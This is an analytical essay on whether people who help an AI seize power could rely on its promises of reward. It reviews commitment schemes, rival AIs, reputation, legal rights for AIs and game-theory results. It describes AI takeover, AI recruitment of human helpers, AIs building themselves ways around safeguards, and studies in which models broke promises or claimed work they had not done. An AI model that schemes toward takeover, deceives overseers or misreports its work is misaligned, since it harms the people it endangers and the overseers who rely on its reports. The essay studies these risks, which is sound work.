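An AI that could lock up its 1,000 helpers for $100 million a year would have little reason to fear them, so they could count on their reward only if something else made the AI deliver it. A tenant who can't force her landlord to return a deposit can still rely on a lease she read before signing and a court that will be there to enforce it when she moves out. Helpers would likewise need a substitute for leverage that they can check before they help and that will still bind the AI after it has won.

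### Payment in advance

A helper who doubts the AI's promise can ask it to pay first, and can easily check whether the money has arrived. But after the victory the AI could cancel the helper's bank balance and take the house they bought with it. It couldn't take back what they had already used, such as a year of travel or a cure for a disease. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) imagine AIs paying people with vaccines and cancer cures. A patient cured before the takeover would still have benefited, though the AI could harm them later.

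Suppose a helper expects to live another 40 years and values each ordinary year at 1. The AI pays her so well that the two years before its takeover are worth 3 each, and then it kills her. She gets 6 instead of 40, which is a bad bargain. But if she is sure that the AI will win in two years and kill her whether or not she helps, she gets 6 by helping and 2 by refusing, and she might take the money. An AI could recruit people like her even if they didn't believe anything it said about the future.

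The AI could not give the larger reward this way, because it can't share control of a world it doesn't yet control.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for how governments should manage advanced AI, suggests that AI agents put up collateral in their ordinary dealings. The collateral compensates the other party if the agent misbehaves, and impartial mediators settle disputes. This works as long as the AI can't overrule whoever holds the collateral, but a victorious AI could overrule anyone.

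### Keys to the AI's own computers

The tennis club's volunteers would be in a better position if they owned the nets. The founders could find other people to sweep the courts, but nobody could play until the volunteers brought the nets out.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes something like this for citizens whose work AI has replaced. A government could share out the wealth that AI creates, but a later government could stop the payments. Under the proposal, each person would therefore also receive a unique key to a portion of the country's computing power, which only that person could switch on or lease to others. People could then withhold computing power much as workers can withhold labor now.

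This would help citizens under a government that still obeys its own laws. Such a government could abolish the keys, but seizing them from millions of people at once would be more noticeable than trimming a payment every year, and so more likely to provoke resistance.

Holding the keys to computing power would seem at first to give an AI's helpers much more leverage than a strike. Suppose 1,000 helpers held the keys to 1 percent of all computing power, and switching it off cut world output by 1 percent. If world output were $100 trillion, they could cost the AI $1 trillion a year, or $1 billion per helper, compared with $10,000 per helper in a strike. Better machines would make the helpers' labor less valuable but would not weaken this leverage, because the machines would run on the chips that the helpers had locked.

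But the AI could build more chips without locks. If it doubled the world's computing power every year, the helpers' share would fall from 1 percent to about a thousandth of 1 percent in ten years. It could also break the locks, or force the helpers to open them. An engineer can test a lock against today's AI but not against the one that will exist after the victory. The AI might offer to help design a better lock, but *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* points out that an AI clever enough to build a strong safeguard could also leave itself a way around it.

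Salib and Goldstein mention a harsher possibility in a footnote, a "dead hand" system that would destroy resources the AI valued if it took over. Helpers might install a device that would destroy 2 percent of the AI's chips unless they entered a code every month. In principle, this could let them demand nearly 2 percent of output, even if they could not remove the AI. But the AI would have years to find the device, disarm it or extract the code, and very few helpers could outwit it for that long.

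### Other AIs as referees

There might be other AIs. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues for giving AIs legal personhood, including the right to own the computing power they need and their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Each AI would then have something to lose, so if one attempted a takeover, the others would share with humans "an immediate rational interest in suppressing the threat."

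This arrangement is meant to protect people from a takeover, so it doesn't protect a helper who wants the takeover to succeed. That helper would need several AIs to win together and then make each other honor their promises to humans.

It's hard to see why rival AIs would protect the human helpers. In the earlier example of three warlords, the weakest kept his place because the second strongest feared being removed next. An AI that watched another AI cheat some humans might not expect the same treatment, since, unlike them, it could fight back. Rival AIs might compete for the helpers' support, but they would offer only as much as that support added to their strength.

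Rivalry between AIs might not last either. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* suggests that two superintelligences could jointly supervise the building of a third that both trusted, and gradually hand over power to it. Helpers might see several competing AIs before the takeover and have no way of knowing whether those AIs had already agreed to merge.

Competition could even make things worse. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* notes that AIs in an industrial race might be unable to treat people kindly and still keep up. An AI that set aside land for people would fall behind one that covered it with factories.

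### A reputation worth protecting

People often keep promises because others are watching, even when the person they promised can't punish them. A shopkeeper may deal fairly with a tourist he'll never see again because his neighbors might hear if he cheated.

European governments broke treaties with Native American tribes while making treaties with each other, and the damage to their reputations evidently wasn't enough to stop them. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* adds that these governments weren't regarded as very trustworthy in the first place. Their European treaty partners may also have cared little about how they treated the tribes.

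A victorious AI would have even fewer observers, because it would already control everyone on earth. Redwood Research considers some stranger possibilities. The AI might eventually meet aliens who cared how it had treated humans. It might suspect that it was in a simulation whose makers were watching, and so couldn't be certain that it had won. Or it might try what philosophers call acausal trade. It would treat people as some distant civilization would wish, hoping that similar reasoning would lead that civilization to do something for it, even if the two never made contact.

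These ideas are speculative, but they can't be dismissed just because they are unlikely, since a small reward would use so little of the AI's resources. Suppose rewarding its helpers would take one billionth of everything the AI will ever have. Suppose also that it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting aliens who care whether it did, and that a good reputation with them would be worth a hundred-thousandth of its resources. The expected gain is then one hundred-millionth of its resources, or ten times what the reward would use.

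The same reputation would not justify giving helpers 1 percent of everything, because the AI would give up a million times more than it could expect to gain. The aliens would also need to find out what had happened. An AI that controlled all the records on earth could keep the helpers' reward and give the aliens a false, flattering account, unless they could inspect the AI itself. A helper has no way to check any of this before helping.

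### Law and the gains from trade

Salib and Goldstein ask how law could make AIs less likely to attack people. They imagine humans and an AI who can each attack the other or hold back. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If both hold back, each gets 3,000. A side that attacks while the other holds back gets 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

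A treaty wouldn't solve this, because if the AI broke a contract not to destroy humanity, no working courts would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead want AIs to have the right to make small contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations do. An AI might trade a vaccine for some computing time, then make another trade the next day. A court can enforce each contract because breaking it wouldn't destroy the court.

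In their example, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

This calculation leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein write that allowing for it would generally just require more trades, but more trades aren't always enough. If the AI values each round at 90 percent of the one before, an endless series of trades is worth only 30. To make the series worth 5,000, the AI must value each round at 99.94 percent of the last. With one trade a day, that means valuing next year's income at about 80 percent of this year's, which takes little patience. With one trade a year, hardly anyone would be patient enough. Peace therefore depends on trade being valuable and frequent, and on the AI expecting it to continue.

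Some evidence suggests that trade discourages violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who received a chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases, each group could still hurt the other and had something to sell.

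Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme would fail if people had nothing left to offer an AI. They think human labor could stay valuable for a long time, for the reasons Smith gives about comparative advantage. They also acknowledge the same weakness, that an AI short of energy might prefer to take the energy people live on.

Their argument also shows why a helper's position gets worse at the moment of victory. Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources, and the AI has a 95 percent chance of winning it. If they fight, the AI can expect 76 percent of the original resources and humanity 4 percent. Peace would save the other 20 percent, so both sides could do better by agreeing on a split. After the war, that 20 percent is gone, so the AI no longer saves anything by giving the helpers a share in return for peace.

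*Consider granting AIs freedom* makes a similar case for granting AIs legal rights to give them a reason to avoid violent rebellion and theft. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues against such rights because an AI can copy itself in seconds, and a population of AIs with property and votes might soon outgrow the human population. Salib and Goldstein share part of this concern and would deny AIs the right to reproduce freely.

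Whichever side is right, an AI whose promises people could rely on would not need a conspiracy. It could trade its inventions to the public for property and influence, and grow rich without a fight. A helper who trusts its promises therefore has to explain why the AI is planning a takeover instead. The AI may want more than anyone would sell it, or it may expect the public not to believe its promises, and either explanation should worry the helper.

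### When people make the promise

Some AI safety researchers have proposed the reverse bargain, in which people hold the power and promise to pay an AI. A company would make the offer to an early misaligned AI, one with less than a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. The AI would admit that it was misaligned, or do honest work on making later AIs safe. In return, the company would give money to a foundation that pursued the AI's interests, within limits that prevented harm. Most of the money would stay in escrow until society was stable enough to judge whether the AI had cooperated.

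Suppose taking over would be worth 100 to the AI and it has a 0.5 percent chance of succeeding, so that chance is worth 0.5. The company offers a reward worth 5, and the AI thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the company will deliver it. The offer is worth 1.5, so the AI should accept. An AI with a 50 percent chance of taking over would refuse, because that chance would be worth 50.

The AI has good reasons for doubt. Salib and Goldstein note that under present law, an AI's owners can break their promises to it whenever they like. The AI may also forget the negotiation while the company remembers it, so if the AI reveals its goals, the company could use them against it. One commenter on the proposal suggested letting the AI spend some of the reward early to build trust.

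Even so, the company has more reason to keep this promise than a victorious AI would have to keep one. The company might want to make similar deals with later AIs, which could read about how it treated this one. Its staff, the foundation and the press could complain if it broke its word, and governments could pass a law to make the promise binding. These pressures don't guarantee payment, but they would still exist when payment came due.

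The early AI might instead help a later AI take power and hope for a reward. Some people think this would be its better option, because humans are bad at coordinating and keeping promises. But the early AI would be taking much the same risk as a human helper, since the later AI would no longer need it after winning. The later AI also may not exist yet, in which case the two couldn't agree on terms.

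### An AI that keeps its word by nature

If nothing outside the AI could make it pay, its helpers would have to rely on what the AI itself wanted. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* belongs to the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and it argues against relying on this. It discusses a deal between humanity and a young AI that will later become superintelligent, but the argument applies equally well to a small group of helpers. It has three premises:

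1. The AI would not value keeping promises for its own sake.
2. Nobody could punish it for breaking them after it had won.
3. People could not tell beforehand whether it would keep them.

The argument for the first premise is that the human dislike of cheating evolved as a shortcut, because it was easier to produce than an ability to calculate when honesty would be beneficial. AI training works differently from evolution, so it probably wouldn't produce the same shortcut. Developers might train an AI on examples of kept promises, but it could learn a distorted version of what they intended, just as people who evolved to seek nourishing food ended up wanting ice cream.

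A weak AI might also make a sincere promise that fails to bind the AI it later becomes, just as few adults feel obliged to keep promises they made when they were four.

This premise is the least certain of the three. Today's AIs learn from an enormous amount of human writing in which people keep promises and condemn those who don't. Some of that respect for promises could survive in a much more capable system. But the helpers would need the AI to have a peculiar kind of honor, which allowed it to betray the people who built it but required it to be faithful to the people who helped it. This is possible, since a criminal may cheat the public but never his gang. The AI might reason that it had agreed to a bargain with its helpers but had never agreed to the goals its developers chose.

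An honorable AI could also keep its promise only in form, by giving its helpers seats on a council that decided nothing. Mir Jafar's descendants similarly kept a title without the power to govern.

The second premise follows from what victory means, except for the distant observers that Redwood Research considers. The third is more damaging than it might seem. *Can't we make the AI promise to be friendly?*, a page in the same If Anyone Builds It supplement, explains that people who can't tell a sincere AI from a false one will treat both alike. The AI gets their help either way, so it gains nothing by being sincere.

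### FairBot and the used car

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* uses the prisoner's dilemma to show what would make sincerity the better choice. Two criminals sit in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves two years. If both inform on each other, each serves three. If only one informs, he serves one year and the other serves four. Each serves a year less by informing, whatever the other does, so both inform and serve three years instead of the two they would have served by staying silent.

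Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the book's authors work, wrote programs that could read each other's code before playing this game. One of them, FairBot, stays silent if it can prove that the other program will stay silent too, and otherwise it informs.

Suppose FairBot meets a program that always informs. FairBot can't find a proof that the program will stay silent, so it informs too, and both serve three years. The other program gains nothing by informing, because FairBot could predict it.

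The researchers proved that when two FairBots meet, both stay silent, even if their code is different and in different programming languages. They might seem likely to get stuck and inform on each other, because each is looking for a proof about a program that is looking for a proof about it. The result doesn't depend on trust or on the prospect of meeting again.

Two superintelligent AIs might be able to make deals like this, but people can't make them with an AI because they can't read its weights well enough to predict what it will do. They would also have to predict what it would do after it had become far more capable, which seems much harder. Another program the researchers designed, PrudentBot, cooperates with programs like FairBot but informs on certain "suckers" who would stay silent regardless. Someone who helps the AI without being able to read its intentions looks a lot like one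 of these suckers.

A helper might object that people make deals every day without proof. They do, and the supplement's used-car example shows when this is reasonable. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one nothing, and the price is $8,000. The buyer should accept if the car has more than an 80 percent chance of working. They don't need to be certain, but they need some reason to think the chance is that high.

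A clever seller who can see that a buyer knows nothing about cars will offer a broken one, but might be honest with a mechanic. Similarly, an AI that had always kept its promises to other AIs, which could inspect it, might still cheat people, who couldn't inspect it.

A very large offer is a reason for helpers to be more suspicious, even though they might think that a 1 percent chance of getting a planet justifies helping the AI. An AI that planned to keep its promise would have to consider what it was giving up, while one that didn't could offer a planet as easily as a bicycle.

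### Experiments on whether AIs keep promises

Researchers have started to test directly whether AI models keep their promises. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six simple games. In one game, each player can put up to five tokens into a common fund, which grows and is shared equally. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does better by keeping their own tokens. The researchers told the model what every player, including the model itself, had publicly announced, and then let it choose in private.

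The models broke their announced promises in 56.6 percent of cases. This figure overstates their selfishness because it includes promises they broke to help the group. They broke promises 38.4 percent of the time when they could gain at the group's expense, and 72.9 percent of the time when they could gain without harming the group.

The models often seemed unaware that they were breaking a promise. Another AI scored the written reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. In most of their reasoning, most models either didn't mention the announcement or barely acknowledged that they had changed their plan. A model may have reasons it doesn't write down, so this doesn't prove the models were unaware. But it suggests that an AI could break its word without intending to deceive anyone, by working out what to do next as if it had promised nothing.

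The main weakness of the experiment is that the researchers assigned the models' promises, so that every model would face the same choices. Shi and colleagues argue that models that break assigned promises would probably break their own too. That is doubtful, since people often feel less bound by promises that someone else made for them. Each game also lasted a single round, with no penalty for cheating and no human partner whom the model had come to know.

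*Empty Commitments* (2026) studies a different failure, in which an AI promises something it cannot do. For example, a chatbot with no memory between conversations might promise to remember your birthday. An AI that promised its helpers a reward from some later, more powerful system could be making the same mistake, even if it was sincere. The paper also cites other 2026 studies in which AI agents agreed to instructions and then broke them, or claimed to have finished work that they hadn't.

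Even if later experiments showed that AIs nearly always keep their promises, a helper would learn little about what an AI would do after a victory. An AI under human oversight has a reason to behave well, because its developers may retrain it or shut it down if it cheats.

Suppose a helper thinks an AI is equally likely to be honest or merely strategic. An honest AI keeps 99 percent of its promises, while a strategic one keeps 95 percent while people are watching and none after it wins. If the helper sees the AI keep ten promises in a row, the probability that it is honest rises only from 50 to about 60 percent. If a strategic AI were careful enough to keep 99 percent of its promises while people were watching, the probability would stay at 50 percent.

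Broken promises are more informative than kept ones, because an AI that cheats when people could catch it is unlikely to become more honest when nobody can. But no experiment can safely give an AI a real victory to see what it does, and the AI that eventually won might differ greatly from the one tested.

### A reward that costs almost nothing

The most hopeful argument for helpers is that a powerful enough AI could reward them using so little of its resources that even very slight goodwill would be enough. The AI would not have to fear them or have a sense of honor.

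Redwood Research makes this argument about sparing humanity in general. Keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and almost certainly by less than a year. Over the long run, that would reduce the resources the AI could reach by well under a billionth. Preserving the earth's environment would take more resources than sheltering people somewhere, but probably still less than a billionth of the total. Redwood Research guesses that there is about an 85 percent chance that a victorious AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 70 percent chance that such a motive would exist and be enough.

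Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence would not spare people just because it would lose little by doing so. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he calculates that an AI that captured all the sun's energy would give up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of it by leaving the earth its sunlight. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, which he could easily afford to send you but won't, because he has no particular wish to.

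Both positions accept that helping humans would take a tiny share of an AI's resources, and that an AI with no wish to help would not give up even that. They disagree about how likely an AI is to have that wish. Yudkowsky points out that the argument depends almost entirely on the wish to help. An AI that cared about people could keep 8 billion human bodies running on about 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that reaches the earth, so it wouldn't need a whole solar system to do so.

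An AI that learned from human writing might pick up some goodwill, since people spend a little on animals and on strangers who can do nothing for them. But a commenter on the Redwood Research essay put the chance of even slight caring at no more than 10 to 15 percent, arguing that if training had gone well enough to make an AI care about people as they really are, it would probably have gone well enough to prevent the takeover. These are guesses, and nobody has a way to test them.

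Slight goodwill might also fail in practice. Redwood Research notes that an impatient AI might see even a month's delay as a serious loss, and that an AI might never get around to such a small priority. Slight goodwill would also do little to protect people during the takeover itself, when killing them might help the AI win. Redwood Research estimates that half of all living people would die in a takeover, with a 25 percent chance of human extinction. It adds that an AI might kill fewer people to keep human allies for a while. That would protect helpers as long as the AI wanted allies.

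Even an AI with only slight goodwill toward its helpers could give them a comfortable life. Paying 1,000 people $1 million a year costs $1 billion, or one part in 100,000 of today's world output. If the AI's economy grew to 10,000 times that output, the cost would fall to one part in a billion.

If helpers had a 1 percent share in ruling, the AI would have to give up 1 percent of everything however much it grew, which is ten million times as much as a reward of one part in a billion. An AI that quickly lost interest in extra resources might not mind giving up even that much. But a share in ruling is valuable mostly because it includes the power to change what the ruler does, and an AI might resist that however rich it was. It could let its helpers govern an island and give up almost nothing, provided that their decisions there never got in its way.
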